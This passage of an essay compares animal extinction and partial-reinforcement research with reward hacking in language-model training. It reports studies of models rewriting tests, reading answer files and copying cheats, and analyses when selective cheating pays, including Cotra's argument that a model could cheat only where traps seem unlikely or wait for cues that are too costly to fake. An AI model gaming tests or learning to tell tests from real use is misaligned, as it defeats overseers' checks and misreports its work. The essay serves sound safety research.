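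Wheeler, who tested assumptions behind both theories, notes that they often make identical predictions. One way to distinguish them is by the time between trials. *Avian Emotions* explains that when trials are seconds or a few minutes apart, traces of the last outcome can still influence the next response, so animals can learn to respond after failure without any emotion. Birds show the effect with both short gaps and longer ones, where a lingering trace is less plausible.

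Charles Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed in 2000 that animals estimate how often reward comes and stop when recent failures no longer fit that estimate. In the simplest version, only the earlier rate of reward matters, and the order of failures and rewards makes no difference. *The partial reinforcement extinction effect depends on learning about nonreinforced trials* (2019) found that persistence depended on what animals had learned from the unrewarded trials, not on the rate of reward. That result favours Amsel's and Capaldi's theories but does not decide between them.

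### How many failures show that rewards have stopped?

The rate account does have the advantage of making exact predictions. Suppose a behaviour used to pay with probability *p*, and there are two possibilities: it still does, or it never will again. A failure has probability 1 − *p* in the first case and 1 in the second, so every failure multiplies the odds that rewards have stopped by 1/(1 − *p*). After *n* failures in a row, the odds have grown by a factor of

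1 / (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An observer who starts with even odds that rewards have stopped and wants to reach 20 to 1 needs the smallest *n* that makes this factor at least 20. If the behaviour was previously rewarded half the time, *n* is five, since four failures give 16 to 1 and five give 32 to 1. An observer who starts with a one in ten belief that rewards have stopped needs a factor of 180.

| How often the behaviour used to pay | Failures needed, starting from even odds | Rewards those attempts would have earned on average | Failures needed, starting from a one in ten chance |
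|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 2.8 | 24 |

If the behaviour used to be rewarded every time, a single failure shows that rewards have stopped. When rewards are rare, the observer must miss about three expected rewards (the natural logarithm of 20) before the evidence that they have stopped reaches 20 to 1. The number of failures needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts that one reward used to take.

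Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, works out a fuller version in which the animal has to learn *p* from experience. The animal compares two descriptions of its history, one with a constant payoff probability and one in which the probability changed at some point. The second always fits at least as well because it has more parameters, so the calculation penalizes complexity. It also includes the prior chance of a change, which grows as the history gets longer. Gallistel assumed that the animal stops when the odds of a change reach even, and found that the number of failures needed to reach that point again rises almost in proportion to the number of trials per reward.

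Pigeons behave much like this. In the experiments that Gallistel draws on, food followed a lit key on anywhere from one in ten trials to all of them. After the food stopped, the number of trials before the birds quit pecking was proportional to the number of trials per reward during training, so they quit after missing roughly the same number of expected rewards.

The calculation explains that proportion better than it explains the amount of persistence, since the birds missed many more rewards than they should have needed to notice the change. An experiment with mice by Gallistel and colleagues suggests why this may be. A lever came out ten seconds before each food pellet, and the mice learned both to press it and to poke their noses into the food hopper. After the pellets stopped, the mice soon gave up on the hopper, so they had apparently noticed that the food was gone, but they kept pressing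 the lever for much longer. Gallistel suggests that pressing the lever resembles foraging, where an animal occasionally returns to an empty site to check whether the food has come back. If so, difficulty in noticing the change accounts for only part of the persistence.

### When richer reward makes behaviour more persistent

Behavioural momentum theory begins with evidence that appears to contradict the partial reinforcement effect. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, liken the rate of a behaviour to the velocity of a moving body, and its resistance to disruption to the body's mass. In a typical experiment, a pigeon pecks a key that is red when food comes often and green when food is scarce. The experimenter then disrupts pecking under both colours, for instance by feeding the bird beforehand. Pecking falls by a smaller proportion when the key is red.

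Food that the bird did not earn also adds to this mass. If the experimenter adds free food while the key is red, the bird pecks less because food arrives anyway, but the remaining pecking is harder to disrupt. Gallistel similarly treats it as a basic finding that responding in extinction depends on the overall rate of earlier reward, whether or not the behaviour produced it.

Part of the conflict comes from what researchers measure. Momentum theorists compare the rate of a behaviour with its own earlier rate, while many studies of partial reinforcement count responses until the animal quits. The theory also allows for the shock of losing a rich supply. A common form of its equation for extinction is

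log(*Bₜ* / *B₀*) = −*t*(*c* + *dr*) / *r*ᵇ

Here *B₀* is the response rate before extinction, *Bₜ* is the rate after *t* sessions of extinction, and *r* is the number of rewards per hour during training. *c* represents the broken link between behaviour and reward, and *dr* represents the change in the situation, which is larger if rewards were frequent during training. The denominator *r*ᵇ is the mass.

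With illustrative values of *c* = 1, *d* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.5, and logarithms to base 10, a behaviour that earned 60 rewards an hour is at 39% of its old rate after three sessions without reward, compared with 21% for one that earned 20 an hour. Richer reward means more persistence here, but the order reverses at very high reward rates. After ten sessions, a behaviour that earned 3,600 rewards an hour is at 17% of its old rate, compared with 22% for one that earned 1,800. Constant reward for a quick response such as a peck can approach such rates, so the equation can accommodate both findings. The equation is flexible, though, because the rate at which the order reverses depends on the values chosen for *c*, *d* and *b*.

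Most demonstrations of the partial reinforcement effect give one group of animals constant reward and another group partial reward. The effect often shrinks when the same animal meets both schedules, each with its own cue. In 1965 Brown and Logan trained rats to run down two alleys, one with food every time and the other with food half the time. When the food stopped, the rats were about equally persistent in both alleys, and more persistent than rats that had always found food. Experience of failure in one alley had apparently carried over to the other. In the same year Pavlik and Carlton reported a reversal of the effect, in which rats responded more under the cue that had signalled constant reward.

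It is therefore risky to predict persistence in a setting from its payoff rate alone. Failure in one setting can make an animal persistent in another where it has never failed, and a cue for rich reward can sustain behaviour longer than a cue for poor reward.

Hilton (1967) notes that researchers had great difficulty producing the effect in animals through classical conditioning, in which a signal predicts an outcome whatever the animal does. With children, experimenters usually found the effect when they counted how many times a child pulled a lever before quitting, but often didn't when they measured the speed or force of a pull.

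In experiments with people, *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) found that partial reward made them more likely to keep choosing the rewarded option after rewards stopped, but less likely to choose it during training. The loss during training was much larger than the later gain, which may be why field studies have failed to show the practical advantage that laboratory work suggested.

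### Changes in other settings

Reducing the reward for a behaviour in one setting can increase that behaviour in another, which psychologists call behavioural contrast. Suppose a pigeon gets food equally often for pecking a key when the key is red and when it is green. If the experimenter makes food scarcer on green, the bird pecks faster on red, even though food is as frequent there as before. Conversely, making food more frequent on green tends to reduce pecking on red.

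Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1970 that the rate of a behaviour depends on its share of all the reward available. For the red key,

*B* = *kR*₁ / (*R*₁ + *mR*₂ + *R*₀)

*R*₁ and *R*₂ are the hourly rewards on red and green, *R*₀ is the reward from anything else the bird might do, *k* is its top pecking speed, and *m* is the weight given to green's rewards while the key is red. With *k* = 100 pecks a minute, *R*₁ = *R*₂ = 60, *m* = 0.5 and *R*₀ = 10, the formula gives 60 pecks a minute on red. If green stops giving rewards, this rises to 86. Contrast therefore differs from a failure to tell the colours apart, which would make pecking fall on both.

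### Recovery after a delay

An extinguished behaviour often returns after a rest, even without further reward. Ivan Pavlov named this spontaneous recovery. It is one reason most learning theorists no longer think extinction erases what an animal has learned.

Learned behaviour can last for years. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at a complex pattern and then set them aside for breeding. After four years without seeing the pattern, one of them pecked it within two seconds of seeing it again and made about 700 unrewarded pecks in the next hour.

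Skinner attributed spontaneous recovery to the cues at the start of a session. Being handled and placed in the box had often preceded food, but these cues last only a few moments, so a long extinction session gives the animal little chance to learn that they no longer predict food. At the start of the next session they bring the behaviour back. Extinguishing it fully would require starting the session many times. Gallistel interpreted recovery as a forager returning to check a food source, because an animal that abandoned a source forever at the first downturn would never find out when it improved. The amount of recovery depends on the delay between training and extinction and the delay between extinction and the test.

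Another possibility is that when the old outcome ends abruptly, the animal treats extinction as a new situation and keeps its memory of the old one intact. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* supports this idea. Fear was less likely to return when the unpleasant outcome gradually became rarer than when it stopped at once. By the same reasoning, partial reinforcement should weaken spontaneous recovery, because it also makes extinction harder to distinguish from training. A behaviour that had been rewarded only sometimes would then take longer to extinguish but be less likely to return.

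## Do language models persist longer in shortcuts that were rewarded only sometimes?

The closest experiments keep the payoff probability fixed, so for now the answer rests mostly on how training works. It also depends on the kind of persistence. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a shortcut persists in the weights if the model keeps using it through further training that no longer rewards it. A shortcut persists within a rollout if the model tries it again after seeing it fail. An animal in extinction learns from each failure, so it shows both kinds at once. A language model's weights stay the same throughout a rollout, so it can show one kind without the other.

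### Persistence in the weights

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient update, multiplies a rollout's reward by the change in weights that would make the rollout more probable. It uses the current weights and reward, but no earlier rewards. Suppose two models have identical weights and edit the tests in 90% of rollouts, but edits were always rewarded when training one model and rewarded half the time when training the other. Once edits are no longer rewarded, further training will change both models in the same way. In practice, most optimizers average each update with recent ones, so earlier rewards have some direct influence, but it fades quickly.

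Past payoffs therefore matter only through the policy they leave behind, and this favours the opposite of the usual animal result. In the two-action update, the log-odds of editing change in proportion to the lead that edits have over honest work. Without a penalty, that lead is *q* − *h* while edits pay and −*h* once they stop. The log-odds go back over the same ground at a different speed, so the number of updates needed to return to the starting point is

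*T* × (*q* − *h*) / *h*

where *T* is the number of updates during which edits paid. With *h* = 0.1 and *T* = 1,000, it takes 9,000 updates to undo an edit that always paid, but only 4,000 to undo one that paid half the time. The first takes longer because it had a larger lead and became more firmly established. The formula describes average updates and assumes that *h* stays constant. If *h* rises as the model practises honest work, both habits will disappear sooner.

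GRPO also keeps no record of past rewards, because it compares each rollout only with others from the same group. *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such group-based methods the predominant approach to training language models with checkable rewards. These methods are slow to remove a well-established shortcut. If the model edits the tests in 99% of rollouts and would fix 40% of the bugs if it tried, only about 3% of groups of eight contain an honest fix, and the model learns nothing from the rest. If it edits the tests in 90% of rollouts, 28% of groups contain one.

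### What a learned baseline changes

Some methods do keep a record. They subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model usually earns on a task, from the reward it has just earned:

*A* = *r* − *b*

In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used method, a second network learns to estimate *b*. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) replaces that network with a running estimate for each task, which changes a little after every rollout. Yao and colleagues use a similar estimate. These last two methods need only one rollout per task at each update, because they compare it with the task's earlier rollouts instead of with a group.

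If a model takes the shortcut nearly every time, the baseline settles near *q*, so the first unrewarded shortcut has an advantage of about −*q*. This is −1 for an edit that was always rewarded and −0.25 for one that was rewarded a quarter of the time, so the first failure penalizes the always-rewarded edit four times as much. The difference shrinks as the baseline falls. If each result moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, a baseline that started at 1 is below one half after seven failures. Over a long run of failures, the advantages sum to −10 for the always-rewarded edit and −2.5 for the other.

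This apparent mechanism for the partial reinforcement effect has a serious limitation, because honest attempts that fail while the baseline is high also get a negative advantage, which pushes the model back towards editing. Suppose the model makes 99 edits and one honest attempt, all of which fail, and the baseline is 1. In the two-action update, the honest attempt changes the log-odds 99 times as much as any one edit does, because it was the rarer action, so it cancels the effect of all 99 failed edits. Xu and Ding note that a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the average update unchanged. On average, only honest successes remove the shortcut, with or without a baseline.

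A single training run need not follow the average, though. With 99% editing, about 72% of batches of 32 rollouts contain no honest attempt, and in those batches the failed edits can only become less likely. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show how much this sort of difference can matter. Their policy chose among three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and started with a strong preference for the worst one. With a low baseline, some of their 15 runs settled permanently on the second-best action, while all 15 reached the best action with a high baseline. Almost any action's reward exceeds a low baseline, so the policy settles on whatever it happened to try, whereas a high baseline keeps it moving between actions. The two baselines produced equally noisy updates, so noise alone cannot explain the result.

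By this reasoning, a shortcut that was always rewarded leaves a high baseline, which should help a model move away from it. However, Chung and colleagues used an update that takes larger steps for rare actions, and their problem is far simpler than training a language model. The details of a method can also remove the effect. Xu and Ding, for example, subtract the batch's average advantage. If the same shortcut stopped being rewarded on every task at once, nearly every rollout would have the same negative advantage, and subtracting the average would leave almost none of it.

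### When a shortcut stops paying during training

Models that use a shortcut less because it fails can return to it later. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it. The models received 0.5 points for code that compiled and three more for passing every test.

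From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but most attempts failed because the new tests still contained checks that the model's code could not pass. After about ten steps the models shifted to honest work, which rarely succeeded. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that only printed a message. Both models went through these phases in all five repeats.

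Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest work earned so little reward, and tested this in two ways. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to cheating. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and cheating returned sooner as they lowered the limit from 50 to ten. The results suggest that about 15 steps of mostly honest work had made the tendency to rewrite tests less common but had not removed it. They provide little evidence about partial reinforcement, because the reward changed with the models' own technique and the researchers didn't compare reward schedules.

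The return also differs from spontaneous recovery in animals, which needs no new reward, because here a better version of the shortcut started to earn reward. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes something similar on a longer scale. The researchers trained models in five environments for 100 rounds while adding constraints to close the loopholes that the models had exploited. Scores levelled off early, but the models kept finding loopholes. Later exploits often used the same mechanism as earlier ones in a subtler form, because many constraints addressed the wording of an exploit and left its mechanism intact.

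Penalties can weaken a shortcut that has always been rewarded. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted points for cheating on number puzzles and found that larger penalties also reduced cheating on other tasks. As the penalty rose, cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. The study had no comparison group of models whose cheating had been rewarded only sometimes, so we cannot tell whether intermittent reward would have slowed the decline.

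### How training can reward trying again

Partial payoffs have a more direct effect within a rollout. Suppose a model edits the tests, still fails them, edits them again and passes. The rollout earns full reward, so the update also reinforces editing again after a failure. Yao and colleagues propose a method that reduces this kind of undeserved credit by comparing the model's actions in the same situation across several recent rollouts.

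If each edit works a quarter of the time and a rollout has room for four tries, a model that stops after one failure succeeds in 25% of rollouts, and one that keeps trying succeeds in 68%. In 63% of the second model's successful rollouts, it failed at least once and tried again. If edits always work, no rollout contains a failure, so training doesn't reinforce either stopping or trying again after one.

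This is close to Capaldi's account of persistence in animals, in which a rat learns to run when it remembers a failure because running in that state was rewarded before. For the model, the failure appears in its context as text, such as an error message, and training links that text to another attempt. As with the rat, the order of outcomes matters. If edits always work early in training and never later, no retry earns reward, but if some edits work only on the fourth try, training rewards the model for continuing after three failures.

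The parallel with rats holds only within a rollout. A rat can remember a failure from one trial to the next, but a model normally starts each rollout with no memory of the last. Training could therefore produce a model that tries a shortcut many times within a rollout before giving up, without making the shortcut harder to remove by further training.

How the developer randomizes success also matters. Suppose a first try at the shortcut works a quarter of the time on average. If each attempt has its own one in four chance, trying again is worthwhile, so training rewards persistence. If the shortcut instead always works in a quarter of environments and never in the others, one failure shows that repeating the same edit is useless, so training rewards moving on, perhaps to a different shortcut.

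### When a familiar action stops working

The most informative experiment on persistence after failure uses puzzles instead of cheating. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built text games in which a player must clear obstacles to leave a room. Each obstacle comes with two tools, such as a key and a hammer for a locked chest. In most games the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always works. When the key fails, the player sees the same message in both cases.

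The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million of these games, played by a scripted Bayesian player. After each failure, the player updates its belief that the lock has changed, just as an observer would update a belief that rewards have stopped.

Each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five, because a working key fails one time in five. If 5% of locks have changed, the scripted player's belief that its lock has changed rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The player switches to the hammer with a probability equal to this belief, so after two failures it switches 57% of the time. With one try left, a player trying only to win would instead use the key when its belief was below 44% and the hammer when it was above, so here it would switch after exactly two failures.

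To measure a model's willingness to switch, the researchers took the probability it gave to using the hammer and divided it by the combined probability of using the hammer or the key. Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated the scripted player closely. Afterwards, they made clearer decisions in both directions:

| Share of locks that had changed | Failures so far | Bayesian belief | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
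|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Reinforcement learning taught the models to keep trying the key when another try was the better bet and to give up sooner when it was not. It did not make them more attached to the key, even though the key earned most of the rewards. On new problems, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player.

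Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the reliability of a working key at 80% and varied how often locks changed. More frequent changes lowered the overall chance that a first try with the key would succeed from 76% to 56%, and the models became less persistent. The lower success rate came from permanent changes, so a failure was stronger evidence that the key would never work.

Making a working key less reliable should have the opposite effect. If it worked only 40% of the time, each failure would multiply the odds that the lock had changed by just 1.67. With 5% of locks changed and one try left, the best player would switch after four failures instead of two. A model that learned to make the best decision would therefore persist longer after partial reward, as animals do, because each failure would be weaker evidence of a change. The researchers could test this with their existing games.

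### When models never learn to switch

Reinforcement learning did make some models more likely to keep using the key after it had failed. The researchers mixed in games played by a second scripted player, which kept using the key until it had failed four times, so that the training games rarely contained a timely switch to the hammer. When the switch made up one in 23 decisions after two failures, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned it. When it made up one in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the models had given the hammer, because it kept rewarding the key and almost never had a success with the hammer to reward.

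Models usually learned to switch tools either in every case tested or in none. The games tested nine pairings of obstacle and usual tool. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch on none of the pairings, and in 53 it learned to switch on all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during reinforcement learning, but its tendency to switch there still rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule to try the other tool after a failure.

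Whether a run learned to switch depended mainly on how many groups contained at least one attempt that switched and won. A run with about 35 expected groups like this had a 50% chance of learning to switch, and one with about 80 had a 90% chance. When a switch was too rare to learn within the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times as much training, almost exactly the number the researchers had predicted.

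Larger groups did worse for the same total number of attempts. With groups of 256, the model learned to switch in one run in ten, compared with nine in ten for groups of four or 16. One success in a group is enough to push the model toward the new action, and further successes in the same group add little. Larger groups help a model find rare actions sooner only if the developer runs more attempts in total.

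Removing a shortcut could run into the same difficulty, since the model's rollouts must include honest work that succeeds while the shortcut fails. The earlier model edits tests in 99% of rollouts and would fix 40% of bugs if it worked honestly. If 35 useful groups were enough, it would need about 1,100 groups of eight at its starting rate. The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training method, so the figure of 1,100 is only illustrative. For example, the puzzle models needed more useful groups when the learning rate was lower.

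The models had at most 85 million parameters, and using a key breaks no rule. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, a model with ordinary pre-training. It switched after one failure 95% of the time when the link between obstacle and tool was weak, and 74% of the time when the link was strong. The model could not play whole games reliably enough for reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether such training would make it more decisive.

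Larger models can learn to keep looking for a shortcut, but they do not always do so in unfamiliar environments. GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 learned many different exploits during reinforcement learning on a varied set of coding environments. In similar environments, they tried one strategy after another until something worked, but in unfamiliar ones they often stopped after the first exploit they tried. A small penalty for long answers during training may have discouraged further searching, and nearly all the training environments involved software engineering. Training did not vary how often a given exploit was rewarded, so the result does not show whether rewarding exploits only sometimes would have produced more persistence.

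### Repeated cheating without further training

A model can appear to persist in a shortcut without any change to its weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested three models that had finished training, each on 20 series of ten Wordle games. The models could remember earlier games in a series and could find a file containing the answer. They often took several games to discover the file, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again, which the researchers call addictive behaviour.

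That word suggests more than the experiment shows. Reading the answer reliably helped the models win, so they were repeating something that worked, and a model that has found the file once can easily find it again. Models may also have been more inclined from the start to cheat in the series where they cheated at all. The experiment did not vary how often the shortcut worked. Other games in the same collection have bugs that only sometimes help a player win, but the researchers measured repetition only with the Wordle answer file.

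Vaid comes closer to testing how a failed shortcut affects later behaviour, although the failure was usually another agent's. The agents worked on *ImpossibleBench* problems, where honest code always fails a faulty test. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In one experiment, agents saw a record of a teammate's cheat, and 96% copied it when the record marked it as accepted. This fell to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the teammate. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

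Showing agents that a cheat had been rejected did little to prevent cheating, partly because the record also showed them how to pass the test. Agents had no alternative that looked more successful, apart from reporting the fault as the instructions required. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid varied the label on the cheat but not its probability of success, and no agent had a history of cheats that worked only sometimes.

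Whether cheating carried over to new problems depended heavily on what agents could still see. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted on a first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent with the same weights took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

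## When does a failing shortcut teach a model to stop, and when to tell environments apart?

Training teaches a model to stop trying shortcuts if they fail often, the failures substantially reduce its reward, and it cannot predict where they will occur. If it can predict the failures accurately enough, training instead rewards it for cheating only where shortcuts still work.

There are therefore two hypotheses about what a model learns from a mixture of loopholes and traps. The general-restraint hypothesis is that failures break the link between shortcuts and reward, so the model gives up shortcuts everywhere, even where they would have been rewarded. The discrimination hypothesis is that the model learns the cues that mark the traps and keeps cheating in the other environments. It might even cheat more there than before, as a pigeon pecks faster at a red key when pecking a green one stops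 being rewarded.

### How accurate a cue has to be

Suppose editing the tests earns one point in 30% of environments and loses one point in the other 70%, and honest work succeeds 40% of the time in both kinds. A model that never cheats earns 0.40 on average, and one that always cheats earns 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. Honest work is therefore much better when no cue distinguishes the two kinds of environment.

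Now suppose a cue predicts whether the edit will pay, and is right 90% of the time in both kinds of environment. A model that edits the tests only when the cue predicts success faces four cases:

| Does the edit pay? | Cue's prediction | Share of environments | What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Success | 27% | Edits the tests | 1 |
| Yes | Failure | 3% | Works honestly | 0.40 |
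| No | Success | 7% | Edits the tests | −1 |
| No | Failure | 63% | Works honestly | 0.40 |

This model earns 0.464 on average, more than a model that never cheats. If the cue is only 80% accurate, selective cheating earns 0.348, less than honest work. For a cue with accuracy *a*, selective cheating earns 1.16*a* − 0.58, which matches the 0.40 from honest work when *a* is about 84.5%.

On tasks where honest work never succeeds, the break-even accuracy falls to 70%. With the same 80%-accurate cue, a model would then do better by not cheating on the ordinary bugs and cheating selectively on the impossible ones.

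These figures follow from the payoff threshold, which is 0.70 when *h* = 0.4 and *L* = 1. Across all environments the edit pays only 30% of the time, but when a cue with 84.5% accuracy predicts success, the chance that the edit pays is 70%. In general, if a share *s* of environments reward the shortcut, the break-even accuracy satisfies

*a* / (1 − *a*) = [(1 − *s*) / *s*] × [(*h* + *L*) / (1 − *h*)]

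Adding traps until only 10% of environments reward the edit raises the break-even accuracy from 84.5% to 95.5%. With the original mixture, increasing the penalty to three points raises it to 93%, and removing the penalty lowers it to 61%. As long as some loopholes remain, cheating only when a perfect cue indicates a loophole is better than honesty, whatever the penalty or share of traps. In the original mixture, a model that does this earns 0.58.

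A cue can also be useful if it identifies only a few of the environments that reward the edit. Suppose one in 20 of them has some feature that no trap has. A model that edits only when it sees this feature earns 0.409, slightly more than an honest model, and is never penalized. Because the advantage is so small, training favors cheating only weakly.

### Whether cheating disappears before the model learns the cue

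Training may not reach the policy that earns the most reward. When the model starts out editing tests regardless of the cue, most edits fail, which makes editing less common in general. But the model can learn where edits earn reward only if it keeps making them.

Extending the two-action update shows this race. Let the log-odds of editing be a general tendency plus an adjustment when the cue predicts success, and the same tendency minus that adjustment when the cue predicts failure. Suppose the cue is 90% accurate and the model starts by editing in 10% of rollouts. If the adjustment changes half as fast as the general tendency, editing dips to about 7.5% where the cue predicts success and then rises. If the adjustment changes a tenth as fast, editing there falls to roughly one rollout in 2,000 before the average update begins to raise it.

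At that rate, a batch of several hundred rollouts usually contains no edits in those environments, so training may stop before the model cheats again. The model would then look honest in every environment, as the general-restraint hypothesis predicts, though much longer training could still bring selective cheating back. The two speeds are illustrative, and in a real model they would depend on how the model represents the cue.

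### What makes a cue easy to learn

The wording of a prompt can be enough for a model to tell where a shortcut will fail. In one of the toy environments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, the shortcut cannot work if the instruction uses a word such as "echo", "copy" or "write". The researchers also made some cheating invisible to their monitor, and penalties failed to suppress it. However, they had tuned the environments to produce that failure, so the result shows only that selective cheating can survive penalties, not how often it does.

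Khalifa and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, on number puzzles that all included a note explaining that the model could override the test. Both models exploited this loophole in nearly every rollout. When the researchers removed the note after training, the cheating almost disappeared, even though training had never included a case where the shortcut failed because the note was missing.

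These models behaved honestly unless they saw a cue for cheating. A model could also learn the reverse, and cheat unless it saw a cue for a trap. The two policies might look identical in training, but in an unfamiliar environment with neither cue, the first model would work honestly and the second would cheat. Which policy a model learns probably depends on the share of shortcuts that fail. If most fail, the model becomes less likely to cheat in general and has to learn the loopholes as exceptions. If only a few fail, it has to learn the traps as exceptions.

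Traps that look artificial make the second kind of exception easier. A developer who writes hundreds of traps is likely to reuse file names, comments or an unusually convenient way to reach the tests. Accidental loopholes have no common author and may be much harder to spot. The model could then learn to avoid obvious shortcuts and keep using obscure ones, which the developer is least likely to find.

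Which policy the model learns also depends on how simple each one is. "Never edit the tests" is simpler than a list of 100 bugs on which editing works, so a large and varied suite should favour restraint if those bugs share no cue. But "edit the tests if the folder is unlocked" is nearly as simple as "never edit the tests", and it earns more reward if unlocked folders reliably mark the bugs on which editing works.

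How a model responds also depends on what it learned about cheating from its pretraining text. If it already classes both editing tests and hardcoding answers as cheating, a penalty for one may discourage the other. If it treats them as unrelated programming techniques, each may need its own traps.

Strengthening a model's existing values may not be enough alone. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to adopt a character, using assigned rules in one version and an account of its values in another. They then trained both versions in coding environments that rewarded shortcuts. Neither version avoided reward hacking, which the researchers measured on two sets of impossible programming tasks and a separate set of tasks that allowed cheating. Because the training environments rewarded shortcuts, we can't tell from this result whether those values would help if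 most shortcuts failed. Similarly, telling finished models to obey the rules in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

### The coin that moved

The main experimental reason for hope comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers trained a program to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth ten points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere after training, the character generally ran past it to the end of the level. The program had kept its skill at the game but was pursuing the wrong goal, which the researchers call goal misgeneralization.

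A later experiment found that the coin mattered little. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels where it had been moved. A baseline that chose randomly among ways of moving right did only 3.63 percentage points worse, and the difference may just reflect the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

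Langosco and colleagues then trained other programs with the coin randomly placed in some levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels made the programs much more likely to pursue the coin, and randomizing more levels helped further. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers spread the coins over only the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the program still learned to collect coins anywhere.

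Running right is like a shortcut that usually earns reward, and the moved coins are like traps, so a few failures might be enough to turn a model away from shortcuts in general. But other games needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained a program to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the program still relied on location until the region was quite large.

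The analogy also has a more basic limit, because going to the coin was always the best policy. It earned full reward in every level, whether or not the coin had moved. In a suite that still contains loopholes, a model that can recognize them earns more by exploiting them than by always working honestly. In the earlier example, honest work earns 0.40, while a model with a perfect cue earns 0.58. The coin experiment is closer to a suite in which every shortcut fails, where a model gains nothing by looking for places to cheat.

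### Playing the training game

The worry is about models that understand how people train them. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) describes an imaginary company, Magma, that uses human feedback and automatic scores to train a very capable model, Alex, on many kinds of task. To do advanced research, Alex must understand the world well, including its own training and the people who score it. Those people make predictable mistakes, so deception or rule-breaking sometimes scores higher than honesty. Training therefore favours a model that works out what will score well and does it, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

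Magma could respond by creating situations where cheating appears to increase reward but actually reduces it. Cotra argues that this would not make honesty the best strategy. Alex would do better to estimate how likely it was to be in one of these traps, and cheat when the chance seemed low. Honesty could at best tie with this strategy, and only if no situation in training rewarded dishonesty. If a few situations still did, a model that looked out for them would get slightly more reward, like the model that edits tests only when it sees a feature that no trap has.

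Cotra's *Appendices* to the essay compare these planted opportunities to sting operations and accept that they would probably help. Because Alex could not always tell a sting from a real opportunity, it would pass up some chances to cheat successfully. Varying the tasks and the people who score them could have a similar effect. But Alex could still look for signs of who was scoring it and whether a task was one of the strange, tricky ones.

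*Appendices* argues that more variety could make matters worse. A model can do well on a narrow set of tasks with simple habits, and developers might be able to ensure that honesty is one of them. If the tasks are varied and full of tricks, the model may do better by working out what would maximize reward in each new case. By this argument, the variety that corrected the program's goal in CoinRun could train a more capable model to plan around its tests.

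Some cues are also too expensive for developers to imitate. Cotra credits Paul Christiano with the example of someone factoring an extremely large number, which would cost too much to do just for training. A model that waited for such a cue before cheating could behave perfectly in every trap, and a developer who saw no cheating could not tell whether the model had become honest or learned to wait.

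Cotra's forecast assumes that the company races to build the most powerful model it can with only basic precautions, and the essay's main concern is a takeover by AI systems. The argument about traps does not depend on a takeover, but it does require a model that can notice when it may be facing a test, which leading models can now do to some extent.

Critics replied that a capable model need not learn to pursue reward. Reward is an abstract quantity that the model does not observe while it works. It does observe the instructions, the code and the test results, so a goal tied to those may be easier to learn. Defenders of the argument answered that in training, doing a task often differs from satisfying the people who score it, and in those cases a model that tracks the scoring earns more reward.

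Another objection is that training reinforces only what a model tries. A program learning to play Go has no reason to consider hacking the computer that runs the game, and would waste time if it did. This objection is convincing for elaborate exploits that a model would never stumble on, but much weaker for editing tests, which some small models have tried from the first step of training without any suggestion in the prompt.

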